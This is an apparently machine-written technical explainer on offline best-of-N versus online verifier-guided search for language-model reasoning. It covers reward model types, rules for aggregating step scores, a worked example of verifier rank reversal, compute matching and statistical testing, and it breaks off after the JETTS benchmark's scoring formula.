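# Online and offline best-of-N selection: why a verifier's ranking can change when it guides generation

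## Scoring finished solutions and guiding unfinished ones

Large language models solve arithmetic and programming problems by writing out intermediate steps. They choose each piece of text partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can differ. One way to get better answers without retraining the model is to let it make several attempts and have a second system choose among them. The model that writes the attempts is the *generator*. The system that scores them is the *verifier*, which can be another language model or an ordinary program such as a set of unit tests. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from using a generator thirty times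 larger.

A verifier can also score a solution that is still unfinished. The text from the start of a solution up to some step is called a *prefix*, and a verifier that scores prefixes can be used to choose which ones the generator continues. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early work used step-scoring verifiers mainly to rerank finished solutions, while later work built them into the search. A verifier that reranks finished solutions well may not guide the search well.

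### One problem, two procedures

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, use the following problem. Tom buys three pairs of shoes at $40 each and two shirts at $20 each, with a coupon for 10% off the entire purchase. How much does he pay? The answer is $144. Suppose a generator writes four solutions (these, and all the scores that go with them, are imaginary):

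- A: the shoes cost $120 and the shirts $40, which makes $160; the discount is $16, which leaves $144.
- B: the total is $160, the coupon takes off $10, which leaves $150.
- C: the shoes cost $108 after the discount and the shirts $40, which makes $148.
- D: after the discount a pair of shoes costs $36 and a shirt $18, which makes $144.

In *offline selection*, usually called best-of-N, the verifier scores all four solutions after they are complete. It gives them 0.81, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.77, so A is selected as the answer.

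```
offline selection (problem, N):
    solutions = N full solutions from the generator
    score every solution with the verifier
    return the solution with the highest score
```

A common variant adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer, so A and D would give $144 a combined score of 1.58. *Coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, limits the accuracy of both methods. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that no evaluator can recover a good solution that is absent from the candidates.

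*Online selection* begins choosing after the first step. Say the generator proposes four openings:

1. The shoes cost 3 × $40 = $120.
2. The coupon takes $10 off the bill.
3. With the coupon, a pair of shoes costs $36.
4. Tom buys five items.

The verifier scores all four, and the procedure keeps the two with the highest scores, say 1 and 3. The generator then writes two continuations of each, which gives four prefixes of two steps, and the verifier scores those. This repeats until the surviving prefixes are finished solutions.

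```
online selection (problem, K, b):
    prefixes = K first steps from the generator
    repeat:
        score every prefix with the verifier
        keep the b best and discard the rest
        if all kept prefixes are finished: leave the loop
        extend each unfinished one with K/b candidate next steps
    return the finished solution with the highest score
```

This is *beam search* when b is greater than 1, while setting b to 1 commits the procedure to a single step each time. Some versions use *lookahead*, which completes each prefix before scoring it so that the verifier can score a finished solution.

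Offline selection uses the verifier's scores to choose which existing text to return, while online selection also uses them to decide which text gets generated. Once opening 4 is discarded, no solution that begins with it can appear, although the generator might well have reached $144 from there. The online loop also ends with a small offline selection among the remaining candidates. For instance, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) applies the weighted variant of best-of-N to the final candidates of its beam search. An accuracy figure for online use therefore reflects both how well the verifier guides unfinished solutions and how well it scores finished ones.

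Papers define a step differently. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats each line as a step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) splits steps at double newlines, samples four candidate steps for each kept prefix and stops the search after 20 steps. The notation also varies and is easy to misread. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses K and b as in the pseudocode above. In the "(10, 2)-beam search" of Zhou and colleagues, however, the 2 is the number of continuations per prefix, and the search keeps five prefixes after each round of selection.

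Guiding generation is attractive when correct solutions are rare. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows a trigonometry problem that the generator solved in 0.1% of attempts. At that rate, there is about a 90% chance that all of a hundred independent solutions would be wrong. Good early choices can avoid most of that sampling. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023), guided generation with 20 candidates per step solved 78.7% of Game of 24 puzzles, which require making 24 from four given numbers. A majority vote over 100 unguided solutions, with no verifier, solved 11.7%.

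### Other uses of the same words

"Best-of-N" can also mean online selection. *DiVeR* (2026) uses the term for a robot controller that samples N short sequences of movements, executes the highest-scoring one, and then samples again from the robot's new position. This is online selection with b equal to 1. *LATTS* (2025) distinguishes its step-by-step version by calling it "Step-Level BoN".

The term "online" is more confusing than "offline" because other papers use it in senses not meant here. In *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a judge for agents that operate graphical interfaces, it refers to reinforcement learning on freshly generated runs. *ROBON* (Geuter and Kornhardt, 2025) uses "online best-of-n" for a method that routes each new attempt to one of several language models, depending on the scores so far, but the verifier still scores only complete responses. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) uses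 "offline" for choosing among stored agent runs, which is also offline selection in the sense used here. The solutions don't have to be stored, though; ranking a hundred of them a second after the generator wrote them is also offline.

### Four kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in the question that their training posed.

An *outcome reward model* was trained to predict whether a finished solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to every training problem and labelled each one by its final answer alone. Such labels are easy to produce, but they also count a solution as correct when bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model that solves 2x + 4 = 10 by halving 10 to get 5 and then subtracting 2, which gives the right answer, 3, through nonsensical reasoning.

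A *process reward model* is trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Each label was positive, negative or neutral, and neutral covered steps that were correct and easy to check but didn't advance the solution, such as "Tom buys five items". In the first phase of the project, the labellers were in effect doing online selection by hand, because the solution continued from a step they had marked positive, or from a neutral one if there was no positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. So even human judgments can guide generation poorly if they measure only correctness.

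A *value model* is trained to estimate how likely a prefix is to end in a correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a process reward model, which assesses the current step. The second opening above misreads the coupon, so a process reward model should give it a low score. A value model might give it a middling score if the generator often corrects that mistake later.

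Training labels for a value model usually come from one of two methods. The first is to have a generator complete each prefix several times and count the successes; Zhang and colleagues used eight completions per step. The second takes less compute. It copies a solution's final label onto every prefix of that solution and fits the scores by squared error. Yu and colleagues proved that the best-fitting score for a prefix is then the fraction of training solutions beginning with that prefix that end correctly. If ten sampled solutions begin with "The shoes cost $120" and seven reach the correct answer of $144, the score is 0.7.

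A verifier's published name doesn't reliably tell readers what it measures. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues counts as an outcome reward model, but they trained it to predict the final label after every token (a word or piece of a word), so its score on unfinished text estimates value. Many models called "process reward models", including the widely used Math-Shepherd, learned from counts of how many completions reached the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that this method brings the principles of a value model into their training.

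A *judge* is a language model that compares or rates candidates in words, often after some written reasoning. The prompt largely determines what it evaluates. Zhou and colleagues tried two protocols for choosing among ten finished responses. In one, the judge compared all 45 pairs, and the response with the most wins ranked first. In the other, it scored each response from 1 to 5, which produced many ties. None of their judges was built for partial responses, so for beam search they added an instruction to consider both the correctness of the text so far and how likely it was to lead to a correct solution. This instruction combines the criteria of a process reward model and a value model. The judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates only potential, rating each partial response from 0 to 100 by how good a complete response it could become.

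Whether a verifier writes prose or outputs only a number is a separate question. Zheng and colleagues describe "generative" process reward models, which write a critique of a step, then score the step from the probability of the word "yes" versus "no".

### From step scores to one score

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but selection needs a single score for the whole solution. Four common rules are to take the last score, the minimum, the product or the average, and they can select different solutions. For example, a verifier might give 0.95 to each of the six steps of solution A (as the textbook divides it), and 0.99, 0.80 and 0.98 to the three steps of the mistaken solution C, where the 0.80 reflects some doubt about the shirts that Tom bought at full price.

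| Rule | Solution A (correct) | Solution C (wrong) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.95 | 0.98 | C |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 | A |
| Product | 0.74 | 0.78 | C |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.92 | A |

The verifier and the candidates are the same in every row.

Lightman and colleagues chose the product because they wanted the probability that every step is correct. On their test of 500 competition problems, with 1,860 candidates for each, selecting by the product solved 78.2% and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%. They noted that the product slightly disfavours solutions with many steps, which is why A does badly in the table. The case for the minimum is that one error invalidates a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for that reason, although the average did slightly better in its own tests.

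A value estimate, by contrast, is already a forecast for the whole solution. The forecasts at successive steps depend on one another, so their product is not a meaningful probability, and the last forecast takes in the most text. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score clearly beat the product and the minimum for models trained on counted completions, and that the order was reversed for models trained on labels from humans or from a judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already reported a similar split. This split is not universal. For the verifier in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), results with the last score and the product were within about one percentage point of each other on average, for each of three generators. No convention has become standard. In a single best-of-N evaluation, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some verifiers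 and the minimum for others, following earlier practice for each.

The rule can also behave differently in the two roles. The product's bias against long solutions is absent while a beam search compares unfinished prefixes, because they all have the same number of steps. The bias returns when finished solutions of different lengths are compared, as they always are in offline selection.

### Two senses of "rank differently"

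A verifier that "ranks differently" online may be ordering the candidates differently. It might score finished solution A above finished solution C but, after one step, score the opening of C higher. Selection depends on this order within a single problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains how a judge's scores can agree well with true quality across a dataset because they reflect which problems are easy, even though they do little to distinguish between answers to the same problem.

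A verifier's "ranking" can also mean its place among other verifiers when they are ordered by the accuracy each one delivers. A *rank reversal* occurs when two verifiers are in one order offline and the opposite order online. This is the sense that matters to somebody choosing a verifier. Reordered candidates are one cause of reversals, but only when one verifier loses more accuracy than another. If unfinished text scrambled every verifier's ordering to the same degree, all of them would lose accuracy and their ranking could stay the same.

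On the leaderboard of Zhou and colleagues, two judges from the same family swap places between offline selection and beam search. A score of 0 represents the accuracy of the generator's single most likely response, and 1 represents a perfect choice among the candidates. In offline selection, SFR-Judge 8B scored 0.035 and SFR-Judge 12B scored 0.013. In beam search, the 8B model scored 0.001 and the 12B model scored 0.047. These gaps are narrow, and the offline averages include instruction-following tasks that the beam search leaves out, which may account for some of the swap.

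## Setting up a fair comparison of verifiers in both roles

A test for rank reversal needs four accuracy figures, one for each of two verifiers offline and one for each online. Only the verifier and its role should differ between the four measurements. The swap in rank between the two SFR judges doesn't meet that condition. An imaginary case with known probabilities shows what a reversal looks like when the condition is met.

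### A reversal in sixteen steps

Suppose every solution has four steps. The generator gets each step right with probability 0.7, regardless of the earlier steps, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Without selection, a solution is correct with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240.

The budget is sixteen steps. Offline, the generator uses it for four full solutions. Online, the generator writes four candidates for each step and the verifier keeps one, which is the search from the previous section with b = 1.

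Verifier A judges finished solutions perfectly but can only guess on prefixes. Verifier B checks individual steps. It flags a wrong step 60% of the time, never flags a right one, and picks at random among the unflagged candidates.

Offline, A fails only if all four solutions are wrong:

```
A offline = 1 − (1 − 0.240)⁴ = 0.667
```

For B, a step escapes a flag if it is right, or if it is wrong and B misses it. A solution needs four such steps to stay unflagged. All correct solutions are among the unflagged ones, so B's accuracy is the correct share of that group, multiplied by the chance that the group has at least one member. (If B flags all four solutions, all four are wrong and it doesn't matter which one it returns.)

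```
step unflagged               = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4    = 0.82
solution unflagged           = 0.82⁴              = 0.452
correct share of unflagged   = 0.240 / 0.452      = 0.531
at least one unflagged       = 1 − (1 − 0.452)⁴   = 0.910
B offline                    = 0.531 × 0.910      = 0.483
```

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this selection rule, which picks at random among the accepted candidates. Adding candidates raises only the second factor, so B cannot exceed 53.1% offline.

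Online, A guesses three times. At the fourth step the candidates are finished solutions, so A will find a correct one if there is one:

```
first three steps right      = 0.7³               = 0.343
a right fourth step on offer = 1 − 0.3⁴           = 0.992
A online                     = 0.343 × 0.992      = 0.340
```

B does the same thing at every step:

```
at least one unflagged       = 1 − 0.18⁴          = 0.999
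right share of unflagged     = 0.7 / 0.82         = 0.854
B chooses a right step       = 0.999 × 0.854      = 0.853
B online                     = 0.853⁴             = 0.529
```

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 66.7% | 34.0% |
| Verifier B | 48.3% | 52.9% |
| One unselected sample | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Verifier A leads B by 18.4 points offline and trails it by 18.9 online. A is good at judging finished solutions, but online it sees these only at the last step, after three guesses have usually introduced an error. To match B online, A would have to choose a correct step about 81% of the time at each of the first three steps, instead of 70%.

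We can also work out how much of each online figure comes from guidance. If the last choice is random for both verifiers, A drops to 24.0%, the same as with no selection, and B drops to 43.4%. So all of A's online gain came from the small offline selection at the end of the search.

Real generators can correct their mistakes, which would reduce the penalty for A's early guesses. Real verifiers are also rarely this lopsided. The example shows only that a large reversal can occur when the generator, the problems and the amount of generated text are the same.

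### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison first holds the generator and its prompt constant, because the same verification schedule can help one generator and hurt another. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied how many steps a generator writes between verifier checks. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, checking every third step gave a peak accuracy about 4 points higher than checking every step on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Checking every step was best on the same problems with Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller general-purpose model.

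That result also bears on step boundaries. Four points is more than the gap between many published verifiers, and it came from a setting that papers often copy from one another without testing. Chen and colleagues found that over half of the differences in a verifier's score across two steps were below 1% of the score range. A verifier that works well on paragraphs might look poor in a test that applies it after every line. If two verifiers were built for different step sizes, it is fairest to run both at both sizes and report all the results.

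Their search procedure is a convenient test bed because it can use a verifier in either role. It keeps the best-scored prefixes, extends each one by g − 1 steps without checking, and then generates several alternatives for the next step. The procedure is ordinary beam search when g is 1 and best-of-N when g is the length of a solution. Running both roles through one program avoids accidental differences in prompts, stopping rules and answer extraction.

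The sampling temperature, which controls how random the generator's choices are, also needs a single value. At a low temperature the candidates resemble one another, so the verifier has little to choose from. *Process Reward Models That Think* used 0.6 for every candidate step in its beam searches. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. In its example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero every chance becomes either 0 or 1, which removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions.

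All four measurements should use the same problems. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reports that beam search was more effective on harder questions and best-of-N on easier ones. If the offline test used easy problems and the online test used hard ones, the effect of the verifier's role couldn't be separated from the effect of difficulty.

Finally, both roles should use the same rule to pick the answer from the finished candidates. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) ended their beam search with a majority vote, while their best-of-N returned the answer with the highest score. That design is reasonable for choosing a method to deploy, but in a comparison of roles it changes both the verifier's role and the selection rule. Changing how step scores are combined into one score would cause the same problem, so that rule should be fixed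 for each verifier before the test, on separate problems. Chen and colleagues set aside 250 problems for this kind of tuning.

### Matching the cost

Comparisons between verifiers in one role and between the two roles both require equal budgets, which can be defined in several ways. The usual convention equates N full solutions offline with N candidate steps per round online. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) follows this convention. With N = 16 and four continuations per prefix, its search keeps four prefixes per round and expands them into sixteen candidates. If solutions have similar lengths, both roles generate about the same number of tokens. The sixteen-step example also followed this convention.

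The two roles can also be matched by verifier calls. In the example, the online search made sixteen calls and the offline selection made four. With sixteen calls, offline selection could score sixteen full solutions, and A would reach 98.8% and B 53.1%. So B does better online when generated steps are equal (52.9% to 48.3%), but slightly better offline when verifier calls are equal (53.1% to 52.9%).

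*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) matched its baselines by the number of verifier calls. With 64 calls each, best-of-64 solved 42.4% of MATH problems and beam search solved 51.8%. Best-of-64, the offline method, scored complete solutions, while beam search scored partial ones, so best-of-64 probably generated much more text. If so, matching by tokens would have widened the gap.

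Calls also differ in price. A verifier that re-reads the whole prefix each time reads 4 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 40 steps in the online example, against 16 steps offline. Caching earlier computations removes most of the repetition, if the software supports it. Chen and colleagues estimate total compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs) with a formula that covers both roles:

```
C = 2 · B1 · (L/g) · [ T · (g − 1 + B2) · Pg  +  α · B2 · Pv ]

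B1  prefixes kept            L   steps in a solution
B2  continuations of each    T   tokens per step
g   steps between checks     α   verifier work per call
Pg, Pv  parameters of the generator and the verifier
```

The first term in the bracket is generation and the second is verification. For a twelve-step solution with four prefixes and four continuations of each, checking every step takes 192 generated steps and 192 verifier calls, while checking every third step takes 96 generated steps and 64 calls. Two searches with the same beam width can therefore differ in compute by a factor of two or three.

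The verifier can account for a large share of the compute. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports generated tokens and accuracy for several uses of one verifier, and also estimates total compute. In the estimate for its Qwen generator, the verifier has about 8 billion of the 9.5 billion parameters in use, so counting only generated tokens would miss most of the computation.

Whether a verifier writes text has the largest effect on how much compute it uses. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compared a verifier that outputs only a number with Heimdall, which writes out its reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions with the number-only verifier took 2.0% of the compute spent on generating them. A single pass with Heimdall took over 50% more compute than generating the solutions, and nearly 76 times as much as the number-only verifier. If a test gives both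 verifiers 32 candidates, the total compute for generation and verification is more than twice as high with Heimdall.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, showed that the way compute is counted can decide which method wins. They used one 8-billion-parameter model both to solve 128 MATH problems and, after fine-tuning, to verify the solutions in writing, with 32 separate assessments per solution. With the same number of solutions, the verifier did better than a plain majority vote, and it matched the vote with a quarter as many. They then measured total compute as S(1 + λV), where S is the number of solutions, V the number of assessments of each, and λ the length of an assessment relative to a solution. Here λ was 2, so each verified solution took as much compute as 65 unverified ones. By this measure, the verifier needed 8 times the compute of the majority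 vote to match it, and 128 times to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

The same arithmetic can reverse the ranking of two verifiers within one role. Suppose that verifier A is perfect, but it is a model of the generator's size and writes an assessment three times as long as the solution, while verifier B uses almost no compute. If the compute budget is enough to generate four solutions, using A leaves room for only one solution and its assessment. A then yields 24.0% because it has no other solutions to choose from, while B yields 48.3%.

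Users notice how long they wait for an answer. A computer can write N independent solutions in parallel, so the wait grows only modestly with N, but beam search has to pause at every step while the verifier scores all the candidates. Huang and colleagues timed both methods on a single graphics processor. Beam search was the most accurate method they tested, but it used far more tokens and time than the others. As they raised the penalty on waiting, their system for choosing a method per question moved most questions from beam search to lighter methods. Even without a verifier, the method that uses tokens most efficiently can be slower. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that lengthening one solution used tokens more efficiently than voting over several, but that voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

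No single measure suits every purpose, so an evaluator can record the quantities separately and let readers apply their own weights. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) has a cost formula of this kind, which multiplies the number of generated candidates by one weight and the number of verifier calls by another. Unless one verifier leads under every measure, the report has to name the measure used.

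The compute budget can also change which verifier or role does better, so a result at one budget may not hold at another. Chen and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checked every step with a 7-billion-parameter verifier that checked every second step, at equal total compute. The smaller verifier did better at low budgets, but the larger one reached the higher peak. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found a similar reversal between roles, with beam search ahead at low budgets and best-of-N ahead at high ones.

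### Why cheap substitutes can mislead

Offline tests are cheap because every verifier can score the same stored solutions. One pool even covers every smaller N. *V-STaR* (2024) gives an exact formula for the accuracy of best-of-k when k solutions are drawn at random from a pool of N. Sort the pool by score, best first, and number the solutions from 0. Solution i wins if it is drawn and the other k − 1 all come from below it:

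```
best-of-k = Σ correct(i) · C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and correct(i) is 1 if solution i is correct and 0 otherwise. In the shoe-shop problem, the two correct solutions ranked above the two wrong ones. Only one of the six possible pairs contains no correct solution, so best-of-2 scores 5/6.

Online selection does not allow such reuse, because after the first choice each verifier leads the generator to produce different text. Each verifier therefore needs its own searches. A substitute would avoid running them, and Zhou and colleagues advise practitioners to use reranking results as a proxy for beam search, except for judges that evaluate individual steps.

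One substitute is to test whether the verifier recognises bad steps. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind, with 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, took correct solutions from the human-labelled data of Lightman and colleagues and rewrote them to contain particular faults, such as redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct. The score combines how well a verifier recognises right steps and how well it recognises wrong ones. Random answers score 50, the volunteers scored 83.8 and the best model scored 68.8.

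Song and colleagues then used seven process reward models for best-of-8 selection. QwQ generated eight solutions per problem, and each reward model selected the one with the highest product of step scores. The table gives the average for two sets of competition problems.

| Verifier | Step-level score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3 |
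| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 54.2 | 73.0 |
| Llemma-PRM-7B | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7 |

Math-Shepherd did worse than random answers at the step level but came second in selection. The Qwen model had the best step-level score but came fourth in selection. Somers' D, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05, so a given pair of verifiers had the same order in both tests about half the time, as expected by chance.

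Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifiers reward solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that best-of-N tests inflate the results of process reward models. But two other factors may contribute. The best-of-8 results span only 2.4 points, so noise could have changed much of their order. Math-Shepherd is also closer to a value model, which wouldn't necessarily penalize a redundant step that barely changes the chance of success.

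Neither column measures how well a verifier guides generation, so the table can't show which test better predicts online use. The step-level score should also be read with caution, because it averages over kinds of error and positions that affect a search very differently. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the right steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Several process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, caught late errors more often than early ones, but in a beam search the early choices restrict everything that follows.

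Another way to save money is to test with few candidates and extrapolate. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this fails in general even if the verifier stays in the offline role. Their argument uses the ROC curve. For every threshold that one could set on the verifier's score, this curve gives the share of correct solutions above the threshold, T, against the share of wrong solutions above it, F. If the generator solves a given problem with probability π, the accuracy of best-of-N on that problem is

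```
accuracy = 1 − N · (1 − π) · ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF,   F from 0 to 1

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F))
```

ψ(F) is the probability that a random solution scores below the threshold. For the selection to fail, one of the N solutions must be wrong and the other N − 1 must all score below it. The integral adds up that probability over all the positions the wrong solution could have.

With N equal to 2, the area under the ROC curve is the only property of the curve that affects accuracy. As N grows, accuracy depends more on the start of the curve, where F is close to zero, because the highest score among many candidates is extreme. A test with two candidates therefore measures the area but provides very little information about the start. If T is above zero at the very start, meaning that some correct solutions outscore every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. If the curve starts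 at zero with slope s, accuracy approaches sπ / (sπ + 1 − π).

In the four-step example, verifier B accepts every correct solution and 27.9% of the wrong ones. A hypothetical verifier C gives 72.1% of correct solutions a top score that no wrong solution gets, but can't tell the remaining correct solutions from wrong ones. B and C have the same area under the ROC curve.

| Candidates | Verifier B | Verifier C |
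|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 48.3% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 53.1% | 95.6% |
| no limit | 53.1% | 100% |

The theorem is stronger than this. For any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as the number of candidates N grows, and for any n, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the first's for all N up to n, but as N grows further, one approaches 100% and the other approaches zero. If we exclude verifiers with irregular ROC curves, accuracy never falls as N grows, so it cannot fall toward zero. It can still approach 100%, so a test with small N sets no useful upper bound on accuracy at larger N.

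Dorner and colleagues checked the formula by sampling and scoring 1,000 solutions to each of a few problems. On one grade-school problem, several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three candidates, but differently with more. Across the whole test set of grade-school problems, verifiers of 4 and 32 billion parameters from the same family performed equally at low compute but differently at higher compute. The proof covers only single problems, so the test-set result supports the idea for averages but doesn't prove it.

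Some measures that take little compute do predict how much a verifier will help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 generators with 12 verifiers. Each generator tried a problem up to ten times, until the verifier accepted a solution. A single round of verification predicted the improvement well, and the correlation grew stronger as the limit rose from three attempts to ten. This is consistent with the theorem, because one round with a verifier that only accepts or rejects already measures the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and that share determines the eventual accuracy. For B, that share is 53.1%. The single round predicted well because the verifier gave the same kind of verdict on the same kind of text as in the final application. Scores on finished solutions don't match online use in this way, and neither does accuracy on held-out examples, which can fail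 to predict how well a verifier guides planning.

### When a lead is more than noise

Suppose that both verifiers are tested in the same role on the same 500 problems, and that one leads by 2 percentage points. On 50 of the problems (10%), one verifier is right and the other is wrong. Only these 50 problems help show which verifier is better. The leading verifier is right on 30 of them and the other on 20.

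Miller recommends computing the difference problem by problem and taking the standard error of those differences. Each difference is 1, −1 or 0, and the calculation is short:

```
variance of a difference  = 0.10 − 0.02²         = 0.0996
standard error            = √(0.0996 / 500)      = 0.0141
95% interval              = 2.0 ± 1.96 × 1.41    = −0.8 to 4.8 points
```

The interval includes zero. If the verifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20, in either direction, would occur about one time in five, so a 2-point lead is not enough to show that one verifier is better.

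Pairing still reduced the standard error of the difference. If both verifiers solve about 60% of the problems, it is 1.4 points with pairing and 3.1 points when the evaluator treats the two results as unrelated. Most of the variation in a benchmark comes from easy problems that both verifiers solve and hard ones that both miss, and subtracting the results problem by problem removes it.

Miller's formula gives the number of problems needed to detect a true 2-point lead. For an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0996 / 0.02², or about 1,950. Chen and colleagues also used a much smaller set of 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school competition. At the same 10% rate of disagreement, the standard error there would be 3.3 points.

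Where new problems are hard to find, repeated runs can help. The noise in a comparison comes from the choice of problems and from the generator's randomness on each problem, and averaging over several runs reduces only the second. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both across many pairs of models. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from the generator's randomness. If the ratio were one half for verifiers, averaging over eight runs would cut the standard error in the example from 1.41 points to about 0.77, and a 2-point lead would then be convincing. However, Wang measured single answers from different models, and selection from many candidates may change the ratio, so an evaluator should measure it with a few repeated runs.

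Eight runs on each of 500 problems give 500 averages, and treating the runs as 4,000 independent results makes the standard error look too small. Related problems, such as translations of one question, aren't independent either. Miller found that accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which consists of 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages.

Comparing verifiers online takes more repeated runs than comparing them offline. Offline, both verifiers choose from the same stored solutions, so they share most of the generator's randomness, and the formula from *V-STaR* averages over every possible draw from the pool. Online, the two searches diverge after the first choice. Even two searches with the same verifier will disagree on some problems, so running one verifier twice shows how much disagreement is due to chance.

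A claim of rank reversal requires that verifier A lead offline and verifier B lead online, each by more than the noise. One can test whether A's lead shrank by subtracting its online lead from its offline lead on each problem and computing the standard error of the average change. If the errors in the two roles are independent and each lead has a standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the change is 2.0 points. Even a significant drop doesn't establish a reversal, because A might lead by 8 points offline and still lead by 1 point online.

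Searching for reversals among many verifiers will also produce some by chance. Six verifiers make 15 pairs, or 30 comparisons across the two roles. If all six were equally good, one or two comparisons would still look significant at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, runs all the pairwise comparisons and corrects for their number. It offers Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false finding, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

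### An ordered test procedure

1. State the decision that the test should inform, and choose the main cost measure to suit it: waiting time for an interactive product, total compute for a research comparison. Choose at least three budgets, and include the one intended for real use.
2. Fix the generator, prompt, temperature, step boundaries, maximum number of steps and final selection rule. Use separate problems to choose each verifier's rule for combining step scores.
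3. Estimate the number of problems needed for the smallest lead that would change the decision. If a pilot run shows that the verifiers disagree on 10% of problems, a 2-point lead needs about 2,000 problems or a smaller set with repeated runs.
4. Generate one pool of finished solutions per problem and score it with every verifier. Compute best-of-k for each budget, along with coverage and the accuracy of one unselected solution.
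5. Run the online search with each verifier at the same budgets, several times per problem. Record generated tokens, tokens read and written by the verifier, verifier calls and elapsed time.
6. Add two controls to the online runs. Replace the verifier with random choices, to see what the search achieves without guidance. Then replace only the final selection with a random pick, to separate guidance from the choice among finished solutions.
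7. Plot accuracy against each cost measure for both roles, and compare verifiers at equal cost. Note any budget at which the curves cross.
8. Average the runs within each problem, take paired differences between verifiers, and compute their standard errors. Correct for the number of comparisons.
9. Report a rank reversal only if the two leads point in opposite directions and both exceed the noise at matched cost. If one of them doesn't, report that role as undecided and add problems before choosing a verifier for it.

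## Measured rankings of the same verifiers in both roles

Zhou and colleagues built JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling), a benchmark that tests judges in both roles. Its results can be used to check directly how well the judges' offline ranking predicts their online ranking.

### Ten judges on one benchmark

The ten judges have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the eight generators have 6.7 to 72 billion. For reranking, a judge chose among ten finished responses per problem. For beam search, it kept five of ten candidates per round, for at most ten rounds. Reranking covered three sets of math problems, three of programming problems and two of instruction-following tasks. Beam search covered only math and programming, where solutions divide naturally into lines.

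Judging took far more work online. Most judges compared responses in pairs and saw each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position. If the two verdicts disagreed, each response got half a point. Reranking took 90 comparisons per problem. Beam search took 90 per full round, or up to 900 per problem.

The score is called normalized helpfulness:

```
h = (p_judge − p_single) / (p_best − p_single)

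p_judge    accuracy of the responses that the judge selects
p_single   accuracy of the generator's single most likely response
p_best     accuracy of a perfect choice among the candidates
```

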